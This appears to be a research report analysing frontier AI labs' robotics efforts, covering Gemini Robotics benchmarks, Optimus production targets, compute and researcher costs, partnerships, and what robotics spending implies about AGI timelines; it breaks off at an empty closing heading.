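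Google DeepMind's training method, Motion Transfer, is meant to help the model find what movements on different robots have in common, though the company has published little about how it works. To measure its effect, the researchers trained one version of the model on a single robot's data, another on all three robots' data without Motion Transfer, and a third on all the data with it. They then tested each robot on tasks that had been recorded only on a different robot.

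Models trained on one robot did poorly on these tasks, and the full method did much better. The benefit depended on how much data the robot already had:

| Robot | Its own data | Effect of adding other robots' data | Effect of Motion Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Large amount | Small by itself | Clear improvement |
| Bi-arm Franka | Moderate amount | Helpful | Clear improvement |
| Apollo humanoid | Little | Largest improvement | Smaller improvement |

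This is encouraging for Google's plan because a company with a new humanoid usually has little data and would gain the most from everyone else's. But Motion Transfer itself helped the humanoid least, probably because its body differs most from the others. A supplier that wants to support every kind of robot may still need a lot of humanoid data.

### What the tests found

The researchers compared models by alternating them on the same physical robot, so that differences in lighting or a worn gripper would affect all of them equally. Their full benchmark had 230 tasks. During development, they ran over 90% of the test attempts in simulation, after checking that models ranked in much the same order there as on real robots.

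Eight longer tasks tested the planner and the VLA together. In one, the robot had to look up which foods were safe for someone with a nut allergy, and another had nine steps with blocks and a drawer. The VLA alone scored at most 44% for progress through a task, while the two together often scored close to 80%.

The researchers also replaced the robotics planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model with no special training for this work, and counted the failures.

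| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans, which suggests that in 2025 a lab could gain a lot by training a planner specifically for robots. That argument is weaker now, because Flash was a small, fast model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since beaten specialized robot policies on average in simulation.

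The next planner, ER 2, still had trouble judging progress. Hansen and Xu tested it on videos of tasks, and it identified which fifth of the task a frame belonged to 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was better at finding the moment when something important happened, with 91.3% accuracy, but its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size is acceptable when detecting that a drawer is shut, but is long enough for a robot to overfill a cup of coffee.

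Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, could also walk and crouch while handling objects, which earlier versions could not. Its hands were much less reliable. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's results for Apollo with a five-fingered hand. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, which also requires lining up the thread. It tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32%. It picked things up more reliably from a shelf (76.3%) than from the floor (45.7%).

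The newest version found is Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced on November 10 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier models, and movements 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, and 凤凰网 described 100% as the largest improvement on any task. If the success rate on a task rose from 36% to 72%, that would count as a 100% gain, but the robot would still fail 28% of the time.

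This version achieved the 96% success rate with metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz. According to 凤凰网, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that its performance dropped little when it moved to the real production line. Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the robots worked or how fast the line ran. If a shift involved 500 brackets, a 4% failure rate would mean 20 errors to correct, so the robot might not save much labor yet.

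### Why Google DeepMind wants to supply the software

When Carolina Parada introduced the first version of Gemini Robotics in March 2025, she wrote that AI can help people in the physical world only if it can understand and react to its surroundings as people do. In an interview on Dailymotion, a Google DeepMind representative called embodied intelligence "the next frontier" and agreed that it was an opportunity for the company.

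Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's cofounder and chief executive, has connected robots to his plan to make Gemini a universal assistant that can follow what happens around its user, including through a phone or a pair of glasses. An assistant that helps someone fix a bicycle must recognize the parts and predict what will happen if a bolt comes loose. A robot needs the same abilities, so some of the research would be useful even if few people ever bought a robot. This argument resembles LeCun's and Li's case for world models, except that Hassabis wants to build an understanding of the physical world into a general model that also handles language.

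Hassabis also has a commercial reason. In November 2025 he told Wired that Google's approach was a bit like Android, its phone operating system. He wanted a version of Gemini that would work almost immediately on any robot body. In a talk transcribed by Singju Post, he described Google DeepMind as the "engine room" of Google and its parent, Alphabet, because its models go into products across the company. Under the Android-like plan, they would also go into other companies' robots.

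The comparison with Android leaves out how Google made money. Google gave Android to phone makers for free and earned income from search, advertising and its app store. Robots offer no obvious similar source of income, so Google would probably have to charge robot makers for the software or for computing time. Those companies could save money by training their own models. But if one model learned from many companies' robots, it might improve faster than any single company's model, which would give robot makers a good reason to keep paying.

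### Partners build and test the robots

Google DeepMind's main robot partners are Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots. Boston Dynamics, which belongs to the carmaker Hyundai, agreed in January 2026 to combine Gemini models with its humanoid, Atlas. Hyundai wants to be able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, so the partnership could put Gemini into far more robots than Google DeepMind could use itself.

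Apptronik also contributes data. It opened a 90,000-square-foot "Robot Park" in Austin, where robots collect real-world data for training with Google DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). OpenAI runs its own data labs, whereas Google DeepMind can share the expense of collecting data with a partner that needs it anyway.

Commercial use is still small. The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 Apollo robots into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). That averages at most 250 a year. GXO would pay for the robots as a service, which lowers its risk if they perform poorly.

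The Mercedes-Benz pilot is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because both Google and Mercedes-Benz have invested in Apptronik. GXO's decision after its trials will be better evidence if GXO has no stake in any of the companies.

### How Musk's companies are meant to fit together

Musk has said that Grok, SpaceXAI's language model, could coordinate large groups of Optimus robots, and a version of Optimus has used Grok to hold conversations. Tesla develops the neural networks that move the robot. This division resembles Google's, which pairs a general model that plans with a separate policy that acts, but Grok and Tesla's networks come from two companies with different shareholders. In January 2026 Tesla announced a $2 billion investment in xAI, the startup that developed Grok, and SpaceX bought xAI days later.

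Musk argues that Tesla's cars are already robots on wheels. A neural network in each car turns camera images into steering and braking, which is roughly what a robot policy does. Tesla has data from billions of miles of driving, large computers to train on it, and chips designed to run the networks in a car. Its engineers have built a learned simulator that predicts what a car's cameras will see after each possible action, and they want to use the same method for Optimus.

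The driving data itself is less useful for a robot's hands. A car controls little more than its direction and speed, while Tesla's newer robot hand has 22 ways to move. Driving data can teach a network about distance, movement and obstacles, but cars mostly avoid contact, so the data contains no examples of gripping a glass or the other handling needed to clear a table. Tesla has had to collect those examples separately, first with teleoperation and motion-capture suits and later with cameras that workers wear.

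Tesla's factories may be the larger advantage. The company designs its own motors and batteries, and it can put its first robots to work there without finding a customer. If a robot drops a part, Tesla bears the cost and keeps the data. SpaceX could eventually benefit from robots too, since it wants to build settlements on the Moon and Mars, where human workers would need air, food and protection from radiation.

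Musk's main stated reason is the size of the market. He wrote in September 2025 that about 80% of Tesla's value would come from Optimus, and he often predicts that robots will end poverty by making goods and services abundant. He also has a personal incentive, because the pay plan that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025 includes delivering a million robots among its goals. Tesla's car deliveries fell in both 2024 and 2025, so its share price depends heavily on what investors expect from robots and driverless taxis. Musk's belief in robots may be sincere, but these incentives are a good reason to check his forecasts against what Tesla has delivered.

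### Optimus targets and deliveries

| Date of statement | What Musk said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Production would hopefully start in 2023 | Tesla was still making prototypes in 2023 |
| June 2024 | More than 1,000 robots would probably work at Tesla in 2025 | In January 2026, Musk said Optimus was not doing a material amount of factory work |
| January 2025 | Tesla planned to build about 10,000 in 2025 | Tesla missed the target and published no total |
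| March 2025 | About 5,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | Tesla missed the 2025 target too |
| January 2026 | Production of the third version would start by the end of 2026, with an eventual capacity of a million a year | The deadline for the start is the end of December 2026 |

Musk said in the same call that Tesla probably wouldn't reach 10,000 robots, but he was confident that it would build several thousand and that they would do useful work by the end of the year. The Information reported in mid-2025 that Tesla had built only hundreds and was having trouble with the hands and forearms. Tesla therefore appears to have missed even his lower forecast.

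The number was achievable, since the Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot, neither of which belongs to a frontier lab, each reported making more than 5,000 humanoids by the end of 2025. Most of their robots went to researchers, entertainers and other buyers who didn't need them to do a full day's manual work. Tesla wanted a robot with hands good enough for its factories, which is much harder to develop.

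In January 2026 Musk described Optimus as still in research and development. Robots in Tesla's factories were there mainly to learn. He also announced that Tesla would stop making its Model S and Model X cars and use their space in Fremont, California, for Optimus. This expensive commitment is better evidence that Tesla is serious than another forecast would be. But making a million robots a year would take about twice the world's current supply of reducers, by Denain and Rivière's estimate. Musk also warned that production would grow slowly because almost nothing in Optimus comes from an existing supply chain.

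Being a carmaker gives Tesla buildings, engineers and experience with mass production, but it still has to develop suppliers for the parts that make a humanoid difficult to build.

### Do parent companies explain who invests?

A lab might invest in robots because it belongs to, or works closely with, a company that already has factories, devices or robots. The company can reduce the lab's costs by providing equipment, data and places to test. It can also make the project more valuable by using the robots itself or selling them to existing customers. The same project could therefore be worthwhile for Google DeepMind but not for Anthropic, even if both labs made the same predictions about robotics.

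Alibaba fits this well. It owns a logistics network and sells cloud computing, including to robot companies that need to train models. Its Qwen team, which trains its main language models, set up a small robotics group in October 2025. Alibaba has also invested in robot startups, and its DAMO research academy has released a robot planning model based on Qwen. Still, when Lin Junyang, then the Qwen team's technical lead, announced the robotics group, he said that agents able to use tools and memory should move into the physical world, a general reason that an independent lab could also give.

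DeepSeek also fits this pattern. It grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which has no factories or consumer devices, and it has announced no robotics program. But DeepSeek is also small, has concentrated on language models, and has had limited access to advanced chips, any of which could explain the absence of robots regardless of its parent's business. It also says little about its plans, so it could have a small, undisclosed robotics project.

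| Lab | Useful assets of a parent or related company | Trains robot models | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Computing power, internet video, Android, a stake in Apptronik | Yes | Partly |
| SpaceXAI | Tesla's factories, robots and driving data | Tesla does | Partly |
| Meta | Headsets and camera glasses | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | Logistics and cloud computing | Yes | Yes |
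| DeepSeek | None that are obvious | None announced | Yes |
| Anthropic | No parent | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | No parent | Yes | No |

OpenAI is the clearest exception to this explanation. It has no parent company with factories, yet it plans to build a humanoid, which Google DeepMind does not intend to do. Counting assets that a lab plans to acquire would make the explanation fit OpenAI, which needs robots for its data centers and in 2025 bought io, the device company founded by the designer Jony Ive. But the explanation would then fit any company that decides to build robots, so it would no longer predict anything.

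Google's assets also can't explain why it has repeatedly entered and left robotics, because it was very rich throughout. It bought Boston Dynamics in 2013 and sold it four years later. Alphabet's Everyday Robots project then had more than 100 robots wiping tables and doing other chores in Google's offices, but Alphabet closed it in early 2023. Better models are a more likely reason for Google's return. The assets did help, though, because RT-2, the early VLA that Google DeepMind presented later in 2023, learned from recordings of the Everyday Robots machines.

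Tesla, a carmaker, announced its humanoid robot, Optimus, in 2021, two years before Musk founded his frontier lab, xAI. SpaceXAI's link with Tesla explains why Grok might run on Optimus, but it can't explain why Tesla decided to build the robot.

A lab's parent company seems to explain how the lab works on robots better than whether it does. Google is used to supplying software for other companies' devices, and it is trying to do the same with robots. Tesla makes machines in large factories, and it wants to make robots too. OpenAI has no parent company with either background and is trying to develop both the software and the body, so it will have to pay for many things that Google's partners and Tesla's factories already provide.

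## What does robotics cost a lab in compute, researchers and attention?

Training a robot model has so far used very little compute compared with training a language model. Robotics places a greater demand on a frontier lab's people, because it occupies researchers who could be improving the main model and executives who already have too much to manage. It may also come to need a lot of compute, because robotics companies are starting to collect enough video to train much larger models. A lab can avoid much of this by relying on partners or waiting, but partners can leave, and factories take years to build however good the AI is.

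### Why OpenAI closed Sora but kept its researchers

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Sora video app, six months after releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power when every frontier lab was short of it. The researchers behind Sora kept their jobs, and a spokesperson said they would continue to work on world simulation "to advance robotics". OpenAI also lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, which had agreed to let Sora users put its characters in their videos.

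Estimates of Sora's cost differ widely. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* put its losses at roughly $1 million a day, or about $365 million a year, while Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that OpenAI spent $15 million a day making videos for users. Since a loss is cost minus revenue, both figures can be right for the same period only if Sora earned about $14 million a day, which is hard to believe of an app whose daily users peaked at around a million and then fell by more than half.

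The Sora team proposed a new model that would make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI turned it down because of the cost of training it. The company had already moved Sora's processors to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products.

Greg Brockman gave Kantrowitz a fuller explanation the following month. OpenAI had two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and he expected to have too little compute even for those. He called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models and thought it very hard to develop both at once. He was confident that text models would reach AGI, and had just seen one take 12 hours to solve a physics problem that a physicist had been working on for some time. He had no doubt that robotics would transform the economy, but said it was "still a little bit in the research phase". Brockman answered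 "absolutely, yes" when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models.

OpenAI kept the robotics research even though it was further from making money than Sora. Much of Sora's compute went into making videos for the public, while a research project has no customers to serve. OpenAI could stop making those videos without giving up what the researchers had learned about simulating the world.

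### Why a second kind of model costs extra

OpenAI kept image generation, though it might seem as much of a distraction as video, because its image generator uses the GPT architecture, according to Brockman. The image generator and OpenAI's other GPT models use different data but share training software and much of the research. Brockman had spent most of the previous 18 months on the computing infrastructure for large GPT training runs, and a lab that builds a separate family of models has to repeat some of that work.

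Robotics also needs its own experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes how researchers test ideas at several scales, generate synthetic data and train unreleased models before the final run, which produces the model a lab releases. At all three companies that Epoch AI compared, including the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs used less than half of the research compute.

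Suppose a model's final training run uses a quarter of the compute needed to develop it. If a lab's main model takes 100 units for its final run, it takes 400 in total. A separate video model with a final run of 20 units adds another 80. Adapting the main model to robots instead adds only 8 units, 2 for extra training and 6 for experiments. Each time the lab develops a new main model, most of the improvements carry over to the robots, while a separate video model needs another large round of training to keep up.

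Before 2020, the largest computer vision models used about as much training compute as the largest language models, according to Epoch AI. Language models then grew much faster, and stand-alone vision models never caught up. Developers added vision to their largest language models instead. In November 2026, OpenAI decided to run robots on its general models, betting that robot control, like vision, will be built into them.

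### How much compute do robot models use?

Epoch AI estimated that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically use about 1% as much training compute as frontier models. That estimate compares two trend lines in August 2025, and many individual robot models used a smaller share. The table pairs some of them with general models from around the same time, using Epoch AI's estimates of the number of arithmetic operations in training.

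| Robot model | Operations | General model | Operations | Robot model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand (2019) | 8.6 × 10^20 | GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) | 5.7 × 10^23 | GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.7% |
| Figure's Helix (2025) | 8.8 × 10^22 | GPT-4.5 (2025) | 2.1 × 10^26 | 0.04% |
| Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 (2025) | 5.8 × 10^23 | Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 0.1% |

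These figures overstate the compute used for robotics training when a robot model starts from a pretrained vision-language model, because Epoch AI counts the pretraining too. The largest amount of robotics-specific training it found was about 10^23 operations, for GR00T-N1.5. But the figures leave out the compute that developers use to run simulations, which were a large part of the work on the Rubik's Cube hand.

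Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a robot model with 10^23 operations would then take about 69,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $140,000, while training Grok 4 would cost about $700 million. A hundred people recording robot data for 1,500 useful hours each a year, at $30 per useful hour, would cost $4.5 million a year. Even if experiments made the robot training ten times as expensive, the lab would spend about three times as much on the people recording data as on compute.

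Epoch AI thinks robotics labs have enough chips, and suggests that scarce data and hardware constraints hold them back instead. Many of the best robot models come from companies that also train far larger language models, so they could have trained the robot models with more compute if they had expected it to help. Epoch AI also suggests that robots could improve quickly if the data and hardware constraints eased, because the chips already exist.

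The estimate is more than a year old and excludes Gemini Robotics. Epoch AI left out models whose compute it could not estimate to within a factor of about 30. The comparison can also mislead when a general model controls a robot. Under Epoch AI's counting rule, all of GPT-6 Astra's training compute would count toward a robot that Astra controls directly, so the gap would disappear even though nobody had trained a bigger robot model.

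### Could more data make robotics short of compute?

A common rule of thumb for training neural networks of this kind is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens it trains on. A million hours of video, the most that Dyna Robotics used, contains about 7.2 trillion tokens at ten frames a second and 200 tokens a frame. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on all of it takes about 3 × 10^23 operations, or some $420,000 at the prices assumed above.

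Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much video would take a hundred times as much compute, or 3 × 10^25 operations, and cost $42 million. That amount of compute is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. A frontier lab could afford it, but would have noticeably fewer chips for other work.

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, put most leading robot models at 5 to 14 billion parameters, compared with trillions for the largest language models. It noted early signs that larger robot models can do more, but considered it an open question whether scaling them would be as worthwhile as it was for language models.

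Figure is betting that it will. Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale commits compute worth $3.5 billion* (2026) describes a deal that could give Figure up to 100,000 Nvidia chips. At the speed assumed above, that many chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than 3,000 times what Helix took and nearly as much as Grok 3. Figure had raised only $1.9 billion in total (Koetsier, *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale*, 2026), so it will probably need a lot more money from investors.

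Figure also plans to spend $1 billion in a year on paying people to film themselves doing chores such as folding laundry. One month in, its robots' success at chores had risen sixfold, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*. The earlier success rate therefore can't have been above 17%. The two purchases make sense together, because a company that buys that much video needs somewhere to train on it.

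Robotics therefore seems to have been short of data much more than compute, but getting enough data would help to create a compute shortage. Robotics at a lab like OpenAI would then use chips that could have gone to its coding agents or its next general model. Figure can't get its chips quickly either, as Nscale expects to install the first of them in the second half of 2027, about a year after the deal.

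### Which researchers does robotics take?

Some of the people in a robotics program have skills that are much more useful to the rest of the lab than others. Humanoid.guide reported that four of OpenAI's 19 robotics openings were for work on actuators, the motorized joints of a robot, while others involved circuit boards, heat simulation and firmware. Hiring an actuator engineer costs OpenAI a salary but doesn't slow work on GPT. If all 19 people earned $500,000 a year, their salaries would total $9.5 million, less than a tenth of OpenAI's average daily operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

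A lab gives up more when it assigns a machine-learning researcher to robotics, because of the other work that person could do. In 2020, OpenAI's roboticists could help with language models, which were improving fast. In March 2026, the Sora researchers had a less obvious alternative, since they specialized in video and OpenAI was leaving that business. The company therefore gave up relatively little by moving them to robotics. Their division's leader, Aditya Ramesh, had previously led work on OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. The Sora researchers' separate branch of research was worth less to OpenAI once GPT-6 Astra could control robots.

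A lab that neglects robotics can also lose researchers. Researchers who worked on Google DeepMind's RT-2 and PaLM-E, an earlier model that connected language to robot control, later founded Generalist, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. Karol Hausman and Sergey Levine also worked on robot learning at Google before they helped found Physical Intelligence. Google funded some of the field's most important early research, and start-ups now benefit from the experience its researchers gained. Similarly, Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues left OpenAI in 2017 to start the robotics company Covariant.

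Some people have moved the other way, including Aaron Saunders, the former chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics, who now works at Google DeepMind. His move shows that a lab can hire people with robotics experience later if it has to. But it may have to pay them heavily, and a few senior hires don't replace a team that has worked together for years.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who joined OpenAI from Meta in November 2024, resigned in March 2026 over an agreement that let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks. Hers is the company's best-known robotics departure, and it had little to do with resources. In a post quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026), she accepted that AI has a role in national security but said OpenAI had not thought enough about letting AI spy on Americans without a court's oversight or kill without a person's permission.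 She also described the announcement as rushed and lacking defined guardrails, TechBriefly (2026) reported.

Many headlines called her OpenAI's head of robotics, but OpenAI told The Decoder that she had been responsible for hardware and operations, and that Ramesh led the division (*OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026). The company said its Pentagon contract ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, though The Decoder noted that the contract's "all lawful use" wording left room for interpretation.

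Her resignation is weak evidence about how much OpenAI cared about robots. The company said it had no plans to replace her, which might suggest robotics was a low priority, but less than three months later it was advertising for hardware engineers. Her resignation does show that a lab can lose robotics staff because of its other business. People who build robots may have particular reason to worry about autonomous weapons.

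### "Side quests"

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff in March 2026 that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests". Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's leaders saw Anthropic's rise as a "wake-up call" and were looking for lower-priority work to cut. Simo was pausing all side quests to concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. The Sora announcement came a week later. (Shao attributes the remark about side quests to Altman and dates it to 2025, but the reports from March 2026 credit Simo.)

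The pressure came from coding agents, which businesses were already paying for. Brockman admitted to Kantrowitz that OpenAI had fallen behind in making them useful. Its models had the best results in programming competitions, but the company had put too little work into the messy code programmers face at work. It got serious about this only around mid-2025. More chips alone would not have fixed the problem, because someone first had to notice it and make it a priority.

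Anthropic had concentrated on coding and had neither a video app nor a robotics team. This fits the idea that side projects hold a lab back even when they use few resources, but it doesn't prove it. OpenAI also had a huge consumer business to run, and its robotics team was small, so robotics probably explains little of its delay in coding.

Simo's order didn't stop the robotics program either. Semafor, again citing The Wall Street Journal, listed robotics among the longer-term bets that OpenAI would focus on alongside coding, and Altman announced OpenAI Robotics two months later. A project apparently counted as a side quest if it took a lot of compute from the main products and earned too little in return. 宋 saw a broader habit of OpenAI folding separate teams into its main work once its leaders think general models will soon do the same job, though that describes November's reorganization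 better than March's cuts.

Executives' time is also limited. Simo went on medical leave in April and later gave up her full-time role, and eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role* reported that Brockman and two other executives would divide her responsibilities. The chief revenue officer now reports to Brockman, as the applied robotics and hardware teams have since November. If a supplier delivers faulty motors in the same week that a large customer threatens to leave, Brockman will probably deal with the customer first.

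### Letting other companies build the robots

Before rebuilding its own robotics team, OpenAI invested in the humanoid makers 1X, in 2023, and Figure, in 2024. It also invested in 2024 in Physical Intelligence, which develops models to control robots. An investment takes almost no compute or research time and pays off if the company succeeds. But the lab's own researchers learn little from it, and a minority investor usually can't demand the company's data.

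DeepSeek has also taken this route. 宋 reported that the company spent about 141 million yuan (around $20 million) on shares in the robot maker Unitree's stock market listing.

OpenAI took part in Figure's $675 million funding round and agreed to develop models for the company's humanoids. The partnership was meant to give OpenAI access to robots without having to build any, and to give Figure a frontier lab's AI. Figure left the partnership a year later. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a company has to develop a robot's hardware and AI together.

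Figure could leave partly because it no longer needed much from OpenAI. In an essay on how frontier models might affect robotics, Michael noted that Figure built Helix on an openly available vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Once such a model can reliably interpret instructions and recognize objects, Michael explained, a smarter one doesn't necessarily make the robot move better. Training Helix, including the open model it was built on, would cost about $120,000 by Epoch AI's estimate and the prices assumed above.

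This was a poor bargaining position for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra would probably strengthen it, because Astra can work out what to do in tasks where specialized policies fail. But a robot maker that becomes dependent on a frontier model has good reason to look for a replacement, particularly if the lab is also building a humanoid.

Losing one partner matters less to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because their software works with many companies' machines. Start-ups may also do some of the robotics research for Anthropic. Michael gives the example of Waddle Labs, which wants agents such as Claude Code to control robots by writing programs or calling smaller VLAs. Anthropic can sell more of the model it already sells to programmers if this works, and loses almost nothing if it fails.

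### Should a lab wait for AI to do the research?

A lab might also do very little now and let future AI systems do most of the robotics research. Michael did not recommend this, but her essay, which the think tank FAI published as FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), gives several reasons why it could work. A sufficiently capable general model might

- control robots itself, or direct simpler policies that handle the fast movements;
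- build simulations realistic enough to replace most real practice;
- work out the missing actions and forces in videos that already exist;
- invent better ways to train robots.

Any of these could make robots improve much faster than current trends in robot data suggest, and might make much of today's research unnecessary. For example, OpenAI started 2026 expecting to build its robots on video models but ended the year using GPT-6 Astra.

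Astra came out on September 3, 17 days after FAI published the essay. The following week, an OpenAI robotics employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, called the result after five iterations astonishingly good. A painting robot can work slowly and try again, so this is weak evidence about whether a general model can keep a humanoid upright. But Michael had written that new frontier models don't usually lead directly to better robots, and Astra was an exception soon after its release.

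Michael also gave reasons for doubt. Robots may need data that people can only collect slowly in the real world. One possible sign of this is that coding agents had become very useful in neighboring fields without greatly speeding up robotics. Ordinary robot training might also succeed before general models can overtake it, and a lab that waited would then be late.

Another objection is that research is only part of building a robot. Actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey figures that Humanoid.guide cites. Few suppliers make the precision gears and screws inside them, and China processes most of the rare earths for their magnets. Even with plenty of money and manufacturing experience, Tesla needed about five years to get from announcing Optimus to producing it. A very capable AI could quickly design a better actuator, but someone would still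 have to build the factory and test the parts until they wear out.

A small example shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a useful robot requires six years of research at today's speed, and four years to build factories, sign up suppliers and record data. The research and the physical work can go on at the same time. After three years, AI makes research ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the physical work. If a lab starts both after waiting w years, where w is at least three, it has a robot after

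T = w + max(R/g, L)

years, where R is the research needed at today's speed, g is how much faster AI makes it, and L is the time for the physical work. Waiting three years gives 3 + max(0.6, 4), or seven years.

A lab that starts everything now completes half the research in three years and the rest in about four months. It then waits until the end of year four for its factories. A lab that starts only the physical work now and leaves all the research until year three also finishes in year four. The table adds a case where AI only doubles research speed.

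| What the lab does | Research becomes 10 times as fast | Research becomes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Starts everything now | 4 years | 4.5 years |
| Starts only factories, suppliers and data now | 4 years | 6 years |
| Starts nothing for three years | 7 years | 7 years |

If research costs $200 million a year, the lab that postpones only research saves about $540 million and loses no time in the first case. In the second case, it saves $300 million but gets its robot a year and a half later. The outcome depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can know in advance.

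The example is too simple because it treats the two kinds of work as independent. Some research has to come before the physical work. A company can't equip a factory to make a hand that nobody has designed, and it may record a million hours of video before learning that it needed touch sensors. AI could also shorten the physical work by getting more out of each hour of data or planning factories better. If it halved the four years of physical work, the lab that had waited three years to start would have its robot in year five instead of year seven.

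Still, research is the part a lab can most safely postpone. Somebody needs to start on data and manufacturing early, but it doesn't have to be the lab. Apptronik, Unitree and Tesla are already signing up suppliers and building robots, so Anthropic can wait without holding up the whole industry. But by the time Anthropic starts, the companies with the robots and the data may have trained good models of their own, as Figure did, and not need Anthropic's.

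## What does a lab's robotics spending reveal about its AI timelines?

By itself, a lab's robotics spending reveals very little about its timelines, meaning its estimates of when AI will reach some level of capability, such as AGI. Labs with short timelines and labs with long ones both have good reasons to build robots and good reasons not to. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gives some of the earliest dates for very powerful AI, yet the company trains no robot models. Google DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, has given later dates, and his lab has trained robot models for years. Spending is better evidence when it is large, hard to reverse and tied to a date.

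### Why a lab might start a robotics program

A lab that expects AGI soon may see physical work as the next limit. Once software can do most research and office work, the lab will still be short of data centers, power plants and people to build them. In February 2026 Altman said he could imagine "billions of humanoid robots building more data centers", mining materials and building power plants, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible*. OpenAI's plan to begin with infrastructure robots is consistent with this view, but Altman didn't say when he expected robots to do this work.

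A lab that expects AGI in 15 years might start the same program because it has time for long projects, and robots could earn money in the meantime. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman said that consumer devices and chips have much longer development cycles than AI research and need more capital. The same is surely true of robots. A lab that expects AGI in 2027 and wants its own robots by 2029 is therefore already late. Since slow hardware development is a reason to start early on either view, it is hard for an outsider to tell from an early start which view a lab holds.

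Some labs may build robots because they doubt that text is enough for general intelligence. This doesn't explain OpenAI's robotics research well, since Brockman was saying at the time that text models could get all the way to AGI.

Robots also appeal to investors. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and Altman has said the listing won't happen before 2027, as Shontell (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*. He has also promised to show a humanoid in 2027. The timing suggests that OpenAI may want to impress investors, but it was recording robot data more than a year before the filing. If impressing investors were its main goal, it would probably also have kept a separate robotics team instead of dissolving it in November.

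Finally, a lab may fund a small robotics team in case its rivals are right about robots. Such a team costs little, and a lab with no robotics work could end up years behind Google or Tesla. This seems to explain OpenAI's record best. It has invested in other robot makers, then built on video models and later on general ones. A company that was sure how and when useful robots would arrive would have had less reason to try so many approaches.

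### Why a lab might stay out

One reason Amodei has given for staying out of robotics depends on short AI timelines. He often describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of copies of a system at least as capable as a Nobel Prize winner. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him whether such a system would quickly solve robotics. Amodei thought it would. He said models could learn to control robots in several ways, for example by training on video games, simulated robots or computer screens and then generalizing. He also thought they would be better than people at designing the hardware. He guessed that all this would take "another year or two" after such a system was built.

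Somebody who agrees with him can therefore expect a robot revolution before 2032 and still spend nothing on robots in 2026.

A lab that expects useful robots to be 30 years away would also stay out of robotics, and so would one that is too busy. Anthropic may be too busy. Amodei told Patel that its revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and that it was under an "incredible amount of commercial pressure". eWeek, citing TIME, put its annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. Moving researchers to robotics would take them away from this fast-growing business. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had no robots could not tell which of these reasons applied.

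### How far should a new program change an outsider's mind?

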